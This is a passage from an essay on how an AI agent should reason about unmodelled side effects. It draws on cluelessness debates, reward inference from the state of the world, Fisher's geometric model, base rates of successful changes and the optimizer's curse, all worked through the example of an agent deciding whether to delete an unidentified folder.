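An agent can expect its next discovery to shift its view of the catch-all and still be right to treat the catch-all as neutral today, so the point about new discoveries proves less than it seems to. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion, with every proportion equally likely. The probability that the first ball drawn is red is 1/2. If it is red, the probability that the next is red rises to 2/3. The first draw breaks the symmetry between the colors, but 1/2 was still the right probability before it.

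DiGiovanni could make a better point, that nobody is in the position of a person who hasn't drawn a ball. Any adult has come across many considerations on both sides of most questions, without knowing how they were drawn. A commenter on his post replied that people who have information about the direction of their bias should correct for it and use the improved estimate. In the ten-consideration example, that works well if the agent knows that it finds benefits three times as easily as harms. If it knows only that the ratio lies between one third and three, it has to put a prior on the ratio. A prior that treats equal multiples alike, as Jaynes's method might suggest, gives about 41%.

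The two sides disagree about whether to act on the 41%. A precise Bayesian would act on it. DiGiovanni would say that a different prior was just as reasonable and might have led to a different verdict, and that a verdict which depends on an arbitrary choice is not a reason to act. He reports an objection to this view from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who hold that unawareness threatens expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases a person lacks information and still has to weigh possibilities against each other. He replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least say precisely what they are weighing.

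*Unawareness as a computational constraint* questions even that difference. People who are surprised by an argument often already knew all the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. On this view, an estimate is the current output of a reasoner with limited time, and hearing a new argument is like receiving the result of a calculation one hadn't done. This fits the folder example well, because an agent may know that programs don't refer to photographs and still fail to conclude that its search for references would miss them. It fits less well when the agent doesn't have the relevant facts.

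Another worry is that the argument would also undermine ordinary decisions. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a forum post about a paper on the maximality rule, observed that similar reasoning seems to apply to his own self-interest, yet he still did not plan to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Richard Ngo similarly objected that people are unaware of things in everyday decisions too. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. People can trust a judgement when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases, and he thinks neither is true of an action's total consequences over the whole future.

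A disk-cleaning agent can meet both conditions, as long as the question is whether the woman will be worse off. How people use folders is well understood, and a survey of folder owners could provide the track record. So DiGiovanni's argument gives the agent little reason to suspend judgement about this deletion. But it does give the agent good reason not to assume that the dangers and benefits it hasn't thought of balance out, particularly if its training has made it look harder for one than for the other.

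In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for the best critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. The decision rule, maximality, has also been criticised. Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that it is too sensitive to small changes. In the choice between deleting the folder and keeping it, for example, the rule favours deletion if the probability of harm runs from 0.2 to 0.49, but favours neither option if it runs from 0.2 to 0.51.

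Vinding suggests that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths. For the folder, this gives 1.07 when the upper limit is 0.49, 0.94 when it is 0.51 and 0.2 when it is 0.7. The score changes gradually, whereas the maximality rule's verdict changes abruptly. However, an agent still needs to know where its range ends. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that one judge thought these boundaries were so fuzzy in practice that nobody could say even to what degree one action was preferable.

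The judges also praised an essay arguing that an agent can rule out some options even if it keeps its beliefs imprecise. Suppose the agent could delete a random third of the files, which gains 0.3 if nobody needs the folder and loses 0.6 if somebody does. This is not the best choice at any probability of harm. Neither deleting everything nor keeping everything beats it across the whole range from 0.2 to 0.7, but tossing a coin between those two does. The agent can therefore rule out the partial deletion, which contradicts the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified. The judge who commented in most detail called it "a really neat argument" but was reluctant to give much weight to the actions it does not rule out. Such an action can be best under one distribution in the set and terrible under the others.

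Another prize-winning essay defends bottom-up bracketing, which means asking how an action affects each person and ignoring everyone for whom the answer is unclear. The woman clearly has an interest in her photographs, while nobody can say whether a particular stranger in the 22nd century would want the folder gone, so only her interest counts. Aldred reports that DiGiovanni, one of the three judges, moved somewhat towards this view. He and another judge still doubted that it would guide action, because a donation for bednets, for example, seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. The judges did not award the main prize of up to $50,000, but this is not strong evidence that the argument is sound, because its author was on the panel.

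### Models that expect surprises

Economists have tried to describe an agent that knows its list of possibilities is incomplete. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) starts with the case where the agent discovers a new possibility. In this theory, each old possibility loses probability in proportion to what it had, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

Before its search, the agent's credences were 30% for a program's folder, 10% for personal files and 60% for junk. It then realises that the folder might be shared, so deleting it would also erase a colleague's copy. If it gives this possibility 10%, the theory's rule of keeping the old ratios reduces the others to 27%, 9% and 54%. The theory doesn't determine the 10%, and its rule can be wrong, because realising that people share folders like this one might also make the agent think junk less likely compared with personal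 files.

*Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) models an agent that expects to make such discoveries. It adds "none of the above" to the list of consequences and defines a state of the world by the consequence each action would have. With two actions and two known consequences, there are four states. Adding "none of the above" makes nine, and in five of them at least one action leads to something the agent can't describe.

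They then set out conditions on the agent's choices under which it behaves as if it assigned a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to that consequence, even though the consequence may not exist. For instance, an agent that turns down a profitable but unfamiliar action may be assigning a low utility to the unknown consequence. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to decisions that play out over a long time.

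The result is useful because it shows that an agent can take its own ignorance into account and still maximise expected utility. But it derives the probability and the utility from the agent's choices. Both reckless and timid agents can satisfy its conditions, so an agent can't use the result to work out how much it ought to fear the unknown.

An ordinary Bayesian agent has no rule for updating on something it considered impossible. Halpern and colleagues add one by giving their agent a conditional probability system, which specifies what the agent will believe even after evidence to which it gave probability zero.

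In one example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, a bounty makes people hunt snakes, so he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the money, many escape, and his actual utility is −5. This result doesn't fit his model, so he falls back on another model, which includes breeding, and withdraws the bounty.

Their other example is a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as their model predicts, so they never learn that their belief is false. This is a steady state, in which the best action given the agent's beliefs never produces evidence against those beliefs. A disk-cleaning agent could reach one by deleting folders, seeing the free space it expected, and finishing its session before anyone notices that a photograph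 is missing. An agent that never deletes anything could also reach one, since it never finds out how many of the folders were junk.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent will eventually reach a steady state, though perhaps a mistaken one, if nothing in the environment is random and the true model is among those the agent can fall back on. With randomness, the agent may never settle. Suppose it can go left or right, and believes that one direction succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, without knowing which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If it keeps going right, it sees a 50% success rate, concludes that left must be better, and switches. Going left then convinces it that right is better, and it keeps switching back and forth forever.

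An agent that expects surprises can be modeled by giving each action *a* a probability ξ(*a*) of producing something the agent can't explain, and giving such surprises a value *v*\*. Leaving later decisions aside, the value of an action is ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (its expected value without a surprise). If deleting the folder is worth 1 without a surprise and the chance of a surprise is 5%, the agent should delete it only if *v*\* is above −19.

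So the whole decision can rest on *v*\*, which is only the agent's best guess. The formula also uses the same *v*\* for every action, so a surprise from opening a folder counts as just as bad as a surprise from deleting one, even though the agent may learn something from the first and the woman may lose her photographs in the second. An agent could still be more careful about deleting by giving it a higher ξ, but it couldn't treat surprises from deletion as worse.

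Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, do supply a number. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and it estimates the value of each state it might be in, meaning how much reward it can expect from there. When their agent lands in a state it didn't know existed, it gives that state the average value of the states it already knows, then revises the estimate with experience. If the known states are worth 2 and 6, the new one starts at 4.

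The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that had the best possible policy from the start. Over *T* rounds of learning, this regret provably grows no faster than roughly the square root of *T*. A hundred times as many rounds raises the bound only about tenfold, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For long enough training, the bound is comparable to those of the best methods for agents that know every state in advance.

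Zhu and colleagues describe the average as a noninformative belief, but it again depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the agent's designer had divided the state worth 6 into three states worth 6 each, the average would be 5. The average is also meant to be an overestimate, because their learning method needs optimism to encourage the agent to explore. Their proof relies on what they call the homeland condition, that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known one. If that condition holds, an agent that used the average to predict harm would predict too little.

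Overestimating does limited damage in this setting because the agent can always recover. Every round begins from the same starting state, and every action has at least a small chance of leading to any other state. But if an agent permanently deletes a folder that holds the only copy of a family's photographs, nothing resets the folder and no later action can restore it.

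## Is a change to the world as it stands more likely to harm than to help?

The disk-space agent works on a computer that a woman has used for years. She has deleted things that annoyed her and kept things she needed, and the people who wrote her programs did much the same. An arbitrary change to that computer is therefore more likely to undo something she wanted than to give her something she wanted and never managed to get. A symmetric prior may better suit an agent that has just arrived in a world it knows nothing about.

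The argument applies equally to kitchens, hospitals and power grids, and an agent can use it without knowing what each object is for. If it is sound, even effects that nobody has thought of are not equally likely to be good or bad.

### The unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) used this argument to help robots work out what people want. In its example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot's instructions give the vase no value. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

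Suppose that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would take the short route, straight through it, on half of her trips. The vase would then have only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five trips, but if she does care, it would almost certainly survive. A robot that started with even odds on whether she cares, and finds the vase intact after five trips, should be 97% confident that she does.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for several features of a room at once, such as the number of broken vases and whether anyone is standing on a carpet. It tries different weights that Alice might give these features and, for each set, calculates how she would probably have behaved, assuming that she usually but not always picks the better action. It then adds up the probabilities of all the past events that could have led to the room as the robot finds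 it. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the present room most probable, and the robot acts on a mixture of those weights and its instructions.

Shah and colleagues tried this in small simulated rooms. The robot walked around the vase. In another room, it avoided stepping on a toy train but let the train keep moving. It also found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In a room where one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, it inferred that she wanted the train kept running and used the second battery to power it. A robot that avoided changing anything picked no apples and, unless its instructions mentioned the train, let the train run down.

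An intact object is evidence of what people want only if somebody could have damaged it or thrown it away, so the method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Given her starting point, the robot inferred that she had never had a chance to break the vase, and walked through it. Without her starting point, the robot also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and avoided it.

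The same goes for the mysterious folder. After searching for programs that refer to it and finding none, the agent gave it a 16% chance of mattering. Suppose the woman has cleared out her disk three times, and that each time she had a 50% chance of deleting the folder if it was junk and no chance of deleting it if it mattered. The folder's survival then raises that chance of mattering to 60%. But if the disk has never been nearly full before, she has had no reason to delete anything, and the folder's survival is hardly evidence that it matters.

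The robot in these tests knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had written the list of features by hand. The list included broken vases, so the algorithm only had to find out how much Alice minded them. It couldn't have discovered that she values photographs if photographs had not been on the list. For effects that a model doesn't represent at all, we are left with the general claim of Shah and colleagues that action is more likely than inaction to ruin a state that people have already optimised. They use this claim to explain why "do nothing" is an attractive point of comparison, but they did not measure how much more likely it is.

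### A course of events unrelated to what people want

Marklund and colleagues turn the general claim into a comparison between the baseline value, with no agent deployed, and the orthogonal value. The orthogonal value is how good, by human standards, a course of events would be if it had nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the expected value of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of those preferences and drawn from the simplest probability distribution, the one the shortest computer program can describe.

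They then define catastrophe by degrees. An agent's performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

*V* ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

When η = 0, this only requires the agent to do no better than the baseline, but when η = 1, it requires the agent to wipe out the whole advantage that the current world has over one arranged without regard for people.

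The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid in which leaving by one edge leads back in at the opposite edge. One square is the best and another is the worst. The reward is close to +1 near the best square, close to −1 near the worst, and about zero far from both. Before the designer has specified any preferences, either square could be anywhere, so the expected reward of every square is exactly zero. Any course of events that is independent of the preferences therefore also has an expected reward of zero.

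The present state is worth more than that, because people have already been improving it. Marklund and colleagues place it within about ten steps of the best square on average, whereas a random square would be 24 steps away. If nobody deploys an agent, people move the state one step closer to the best square 80% of the time. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before it. Keeping the present state forever would be worth about 4.1, and continued human effort adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8.

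The gap of 7.8 follows from the assumption that people have improved the state and will keep improving it. The example therefore can't show that the real world is like this, but it does help separate two kinds of loss. An agent could destroy nearly half of the baseline value without breaking anything, by stopping people from improving the state further. If an accident instead moved the state to a random square but left people free to improve it from there, a rough calculation with the same settings gives a value of somewhat under 2. People would recover some of the loss, but they would be starting from much further away.

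People's preferences can also match the world without anyone arranging it. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. Their algorithm would miss this preference because it infers preferences only from the results of human choices. Marklund and colleagues count this match as part of the baseline's advantage, since humans evolved to suit the air that was already there. An arbitrary change to the air would probably harm people for the same reason that an arbitrary change to a kitchen would.

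The gap can also be reversed. Marklund and colleagues describe a grid where the present state is close to the worst square and human activity tends to make things worse. The baseline value is then negative, and events that ignored people would improve things. They call such examples contrived and expect the usual gap in realistic ones. That seems right for the world as a whole, but the reverse is easier to find in smaller systems. If ransomware is encrypting the woman's files, someone has carefully set up her computer to work against her wishes, so almost any interruption would help her.

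The grid is too abstract for anyone to care about, so Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to argue that falling from the baseline to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe. They imagine a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. By their count, a program of 12 symbols can describe a world where every arrangement of blocks is equally likely. A world of only air is also very easy to describe. Neither world is likely to contain a city, because a program that short can't describe the buildings and parks the player wants.

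By the same reasoning, neither world is likely to contain the city the player would hate most, which the paper supposes is one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore very bad compared with a thriving city, but much better than the worst case. The paper acknowledges that this argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the player's ideal city had the shortest description, although the paper regards such languages as pathological.

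The orthogonal value describes a whole world arranged without regard for people, but most actions change very little of the world. For example, an agent pressing random keys in Minecraft would do little damage to the city. To judge a single deletion, the agent needs to know how likely a limited change is to make an arranged system worse.

### Fisher's random step

Evolutionary biologists have a simple model of whether a change is more likely to harm than to help. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher described an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its traits. One point in that space is the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism some distance in some direction. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains that Fisher asked how likely a mutation of a given size is to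 help, not how likely mutations of different sizes are to occur.

Let the organism have *n* traits and stand at a distance *d* from the optimum, and let the mutation be a step of length *r* in a random direction. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between that step and a line pointing directly away from the optimum. If the step goes directly away, *c* = 1, and if it goes directly towards the optimum, *c* = −1. By the law of cosines, the new squared distance is

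*d*² + *r*² + 2*drc*.

The step helps if this is less than *d*², which means that *c* must be below −*r*/(2*d*). The step therefore has to point towards the optimum by a margin that grows with the length of the step.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given line. The cosine *c* then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. The probability that the step helps is therefore about

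1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

| Traits *n* | Distance *d* | Step *r* | Chance that the step helps | Average rise in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 16% | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 46% | 0.04 |

A tiny change is almost as likely to help as to harm. Larger changes are less likely to help, and so are changes to systems with more traits. A system far from its optimum has more to gain, so a change of size 0.2 is much more likely to help at a distance of 10 from the optimum than at a distance of 1.

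The last column follows from the same formula. Since *c* is zero on average, the expected squared distance after the step is *d*² + *r*², which is *r*² higher than before. To see why, compare a step with its opposite. From a distance of 1, a step of 0.2 straight towards the optimum reduces the squared distance by 0.36, to 0.64, while the same step directly away from it increases the squared distance by 0.44, to 1.44.

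Of two opposite steps, the bad one does more harm than the good one does good. Their effects therefore do not cancel out on average, even though the steps look like the exact counterparts that Greaves's swap argument requires.

The average rise in squared distance hardly matters for a single step of 0.02, because the typical swing, up or down, is about 0.004, ten times as large. It matters a great deal for an agent that makes many such changes, because the average rises add up while most of the swings cancel. After a thousand independent steps of this size, the expected squared distance has risen from 1 to 1.4. The chance that the system is closer to its optimum than at the start has fallen from 46% after one step to roughly one in a thousand.

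A system's squared distance from its optimum is not quite the same as the value it has lost. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review of such models, gives fitness a bell-shaped curve that flattens out far from the peak. A system that has already lost nearly everything therefore can't get much worse, and random changes may help it on average. But this happens only in extreme cases. If *s* is the standard deviation of the bell curve, a small random step lowers fitness on average whenever *d* is below *s*√*n*. With 100 traits, fitness at that distance is e⁻⁵⁰ times its maximum, or practically zero.

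The disk-space agent chose the deletion to free some space, so its step isn't random. Suppose the woman's disk space is one unit away from what she wants and everything else on her computer is exactly as she likes it, so no side effect can be good. The agent frees the right amount of space and, without knowing it, moves everything else by a total distance of *r*. The squared distance from what she wants changes by −1 + *r*², which is a gain of 1 from the modelled effect and a loss of *r*² from the unmodelled effect. The deletion therefore does more harm than good if *r* is above 1.

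If other things on her computer also need fixing, some side effects will fix them by chance. The unmodelled effect can then be positive, but its average is still −*r*². Fisher's model therefore replaces the assumption that *e* averages zero with the assumption that its average is negative and worsens with the square of the disturbance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Fisher's model is a simplification even for organisms. It assumes a single optimum, and that a given mutation moves every organism by the same amount in the same direction, whatever other mutations it has. The number of traits, *n*, is also not a literal count. According to *The geometry and genetics of hybridization*, one or a few of the *n* traits might correspond to things biologists can measure in the field, but it is usually a mistake to think all of them do.

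The number of traits is even harder to determine for a computer or a house. Only the kinds of change its owner would care about should count, and most possible changes aren't of that kind. Nobody minds whether a speck of dust lands on the left or right side of a shelf. An arbitrary change to a house may well affect no one, in which case the probability of harm could be well below one half, and the probability of benefit lower still. The expected value could still be negative, as in the rare-loss case described earlier.

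The arranged-world argument is therefore better evidence that the average effect of an action is negative than that an action will probably cause harm. It suggests that the effects that matter will tend to be harmful, but it doesn't show how often an action has such effects.

Another difficulty is that the optimum can move. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compared flu viruses growing with and without the drug oseltamivir. The drug suddenly makes the environment more hostile, which should leave a well-adapted virus further from its optimum. Fisher's model predicts that the virus will then have more and larger beneficial mutations. The average reproductive advantage of a beneficial mutation was 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it, and the largest was 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages just touch, so the difference between the averages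 is less certain than it looks.

*Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) studies the case where the optimum moves gradually. It finds that the sizes and directions of the mutations that spread depend largely on how fast the environment changes compared with the population's ability to adapt. People's surroundings also lag behind their needs. If the woman changed jobs last week, her computer is still set up for the old one, so a large change to it is more likely to help than it would have been a month ago.

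Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a way to find the exceptions. They consider enhancing the human body, for example by improving memory beyond its normal healthy state. They ask why, if the change would be an enhancement, people haven't already evolved to be that way, and they call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

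One reason a change to the human body might help, even though evolution didn't make it, is that the tradeoffs have changed. Blood that clots quickly was an advantage when people were often wounded. Wounds are now rarer, and the heart trouble and embolisms that clots cause matter relatively more, so low-dose aspirin, which reduces clotting, can be worth taking despite side effects such as stomach irritation. A second reason is that evolution favoured something other than what people value. Contraception lowers the number of descendants a person leaves, but many people are glad to have it. A third is that people have tools that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg recommend caution with this third reason, since evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't.

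They contrast these cases with drugs that let people sleep less. If sleep only saved energy, a well-fed person could do with less of it. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't understand well, so nobody can say whether the old tradeoff has changed. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) update the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* and compare it to a parable by G. K. Chesterton. A reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should not clear it away until he has found out why somebody put it there.

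An agent can put the same challenge to itself about the folder by asking why the woman hasn't already deleted it if she would be better off without it. Perhaps it belonged to a project that ended last year, so its purpose has gone. Perhaps a software company put it there to track her for advertisers, so it never served her purposes. Or perhaps the agent can do something she couldn't, such as comparing every file with her backup in under a minute. The agent can check each of these explanations. Finding that no installed program refers to the folder doesn't answer the challenge, because it only means that the agent hasn't found a use for the folder.

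The woman's folders deserve only limited trust, though. Human bodies have been under natural selection for hundreds of thousands of years, and ancestors whose blood clotted badly were less likely to survive and have children. Nobody has tested most of her folders. Many are there only because she never got round to deleting them, and her request for help with the disk is evidence that the arrangement isn't ideal. In Fisher's terms, her disk is probably much further from its optimum than an organism in its natural habitat, which improves the odds that any given change will help.

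### How often deliberate changes help

People have recorded how changes turned out in several fields that others had already spent a long time improving. These records show whether deliberate changes do as badly as Fisher's random steps.

Medicine has some of the most careful records on this question. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a new treatment and which get the established one, so any large difference in how the two groups fare is probably due to the treatment. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) reviewed such trials in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*. They found that just over half of new treatments did better than the established ones, according to PharmaTimes' *Limited comparative efficacy is good for trial ethics, find Cochrane researchers* (2012).

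The University of South Florida (2012) reported in its announcement of the review that the result had stayed the same in trials going back five decades. Iain Chalmers, one of the reviewers, had asked in a medical journal in 1997 what the prior probability was that a proposed new treatment would be better than established ones, and he considered the review the best answer available.

A probability of just over one half is close to what a symmetric prior would give, but it may partly reflect how doctors choose what to test. Cochrane, the organisation that published the review, explains that a trial is ethical only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. This rules out trials of new treatments that seem clearly worse or clearly better than existing ones, and one would expect about half of the rest to turn out better.

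Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that their sample contains less than 1% of all available randomised trials and includes only publicly funded ones. Each trial compares a new treatment with an established one, so a new treatment that loses may still be much better than nothing. A loss therefore counts as harm only if the patient would otherwise have received the established treatment.

Websites provide records on a different scale. Companies test changes to them with A/B tests (Kohavi, 2016, *Online Controlled Experiments*). The company randomly splits visitors between version A, usually the existing site, and version B, which contains the change, and compares how the two groups behave. No ethical rule limits these tests to cases where the two versions seem about equally good. A team usually builds a feature because it expects the feature to improve a particular number, such as how often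 people return.

These expectations are usually wrong. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Shum, 2013) reports that fewer than a third of ideas at Microsoft improved the numbers they were meant to improve. About half of the rest made no measurable difference, and the other half made those numbers worse. Google ran about 12,000 such experiments in 2009, and only about 10% led to changes in the business.

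The success rate was even lower at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where 80% to 90% of ideas failed. Engineers had already optimised Bing heavily, and Fisher's model predicts that a system closer to its optimum is harder to improve. The failure rate shows that few changes help, but it doesn't show that most do harm, because "failed" includes ideas that made no measurable difference. The improvements left to find in a mature product may also be too small to detect.

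Used as a base rate, the Microsoft results give a probability of harm of about one third, and the same probability of benefit. But they exclude any harm that nobody was measuring. Each experiment tested a change against the number its designers meant to improve, so the failures were errors in the modelled effect, *m*. The equivalent for the disk-space agent would be to delete a large folder and find that the disk had no more free space than before.

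The average effect of a set of changes can be quite different from their success rate. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a Microsoft employee's 2012 proposal for a new way to display headlines on Bing's adverts. The change needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it low priority among hundreds of other ideas. When an engineer eventually tested it, it raised Bing's revenue by about 12%. A company that tries a hundred ideas and finds one like that has done very well, even if most of the others failed.

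A company that tests its changes does well because it can drop the failures. Suppose a change is equally likely to gain one unit, make no difference or lose one unit. Keeping every change gains nothing on average, while keeping only those that help gains an average of a third of a unit per idea, minus the small cost of testing. An agent can get the same advantage if it moves a folder to an external drive for a month to see whether anyone misses it, but not if it deletes the only copy.

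Neither record shows whether the surprises in a plan tend to be good or bad. The economist Albert Hirschman thought they were often good. After studying eleven development projects in the 1960s, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties they will face and their own ability to solve them. He called this the "Hiding Hand". In his account, people start projects they would have avoided if they had known the difficulties, and their inventiveness then produces benefits they had not foreseen.

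Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). They compared the costs and benefits of about 2,000 projects, including dams, railways and bridges, with the original forecasts. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually have exceeded the forecasts by more than costs did. That happened in only about one project in five. In the rest, planners had underestimated the costs, overestimated the benefits, or both, by enough to leave the project worse than forecast.

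This record comes closest of those here to testing whether unmodelled effects average out, because it compares results with forecasts. It is fairly strong evidence against a symmetric prior for large construction projects. But a project that does worse than forecast can still be better than the baseline. If planners expect a bridge to be worth 10 units and the surprises take away 4, the bridge is still worth 6 more than no bridge. The record shows that *e* is usually negative, but not how often *m* + *e* is negative. Some of the shortfall may come from how governments choose projects, since a proposal with an overoptimistic forecast is more likely to win approval.

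In all of these fields, experts chose the changes because they expected them to work. A change not chosen for its good effects should succeed less often, so the success rates above are better read as a rough upper limit for arbitrary changes than as an estimate. If experts trying to improve a website succeed less than a third of the time, a random edit to its code will succeed much more rarely.

The disk-space agent's deletion falls between the experts' changes and a random edit. The agent chose to delete the folder to free up space, and it can be nearly certain that this will work. Nobody chose the deletion for its effects on the photographs, the colleague's yearly script or the crashing editor, so in those respects it is closer to a random edit. Unlike the agent, a doctor testing a drug would at least monitor the patients for side effects.

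For these reasons, an agent shouldn't use one half or one third as its own probability of harm. It also shouldn't copy the distribution of outcomes from website tests, where most changes are small and engineers can reverse them within hours. The survey of folder owners suggested earlier would be a much better guide, provided it covered folders an agent had picked in the same way. The selection method matters because comparing many folders and deleting the one that looks safest can make the agent's estimates too optimistic.

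## Does picking the action that looks best spoil the symmetry of errors?

Suppose the disk-space agent looks at 100 folders, estimates how much good deleting each one would do on balance, and deletes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the top folder probably ranked first partly because its estimate was too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

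*Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent error with a standard normal distribution, so no single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With 10 such options, the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with 100 it averages 2.51.

If the agent's modelled effect *m* is its estimate of the total, the unmodelled effect *e* is the true total minus *m*. The average *e* is zero across all 100 folders, but −2.51 for the folder the agent picks.

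The curse is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and it is too high by 0.54 on average. When they are three apart, these figures are 98% and 0.07. (The 2006 paper had given 0.22 in place of 0.54, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

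### Shrinking the estimate

The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through Smith and Winkler's formula for normal distributions:

corrected estimate = α × (estimate) + (1 − α) × (prior mean),

where α = 1 / (1 + (*s*/*t*)²), *s* is the standard deviation of the errors and *t* is the standard deviation of the true values. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. In titotal's example, charities save 0 lives per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. That makes α 0.8, so a charity that seems to save 250 lives should count as saving 200.

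Suppose the true values of 100 deletions and the errors in estimating them are both standard normal. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest is about 2.51 × √2, or 3.5. Since α is one half, the true value of the chosen deletion is about 1.8. That is still a good choice, compared with zero for a deletion picked at random and 2.51 for an agent that knew every true value. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also says that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not a bad decision.

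The over-optimism badly distorts the agent's estimate of the probability of harm. An agent that takes 3.5 at face value, and knows that its errors have a standard deviation of 1, will put that probability at about 0.02%. The correct figure is 1 in 101. The true value of the chosen deletion can be written as (*M* + *Z*)/√2, where *M* is the highest of 100 standard normal draws and *Z* is one more independent draw. The deletion does harm only if −*Z* is greater than *M*. Since −*Z* is also a standard normal draw, the chance that it exceeds the other 100 is 1/101. Picking the best-looking folder therefore cuts the probability of harm from 50% to about 1%, but the agent's estimate of that probability is about fifty times too low.

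Errors can be symmetric in two ways, and only the second still holds after the agent picks the action that looks best. In the first, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low for any given true value. People usually mean this when they call an estimate unbiased, but it allows *e* to be negative on average whenever the estimate is high. In the second, the truth is as likely to lie above the estimate as below it for any given estimate, so *e* averages zero however the agent chooses. Shrunken estimates have this second property if the prior is right. An agent that assumes *e* is symmetric for the action it has picked is therefore assuming that it has already made this correction.

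When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, but it can still change the agent's decision, because the agent also has the option of deleting nothing. It knows the value of that option exactly, because it is the baseline. Suppose that deletions are harmful on average, as the argument from an arranged world suggests, with a mean of −3 and the same standard deviations as before. The best of 100 then looks worth about 0.5 but is really worth about −1.2. It is probably one of the least harmful deletions available, but the agent should still delete nothing. The agent will recognise this if it shrinks its estimates towards −3, but not if it shrinks them towards zero.

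The correction therefore depends on a prior that the agent may not have. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use. As titotal points out, people rarely observe the true values, so they can't easily measure how much those values vary or how large the errors are. The curse is also smaller when estimates share errors, so anyone who treats the errors as independent will overcorrect. GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, but it does discount weak evidence. It multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment.

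Companies that run many measurements can make this correction more easily. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The survey of folder owners would give the disk-space agent similar data if someone recorded the agent's estimates next to the owners' answers.

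### When the highest estimate points to the wrong action

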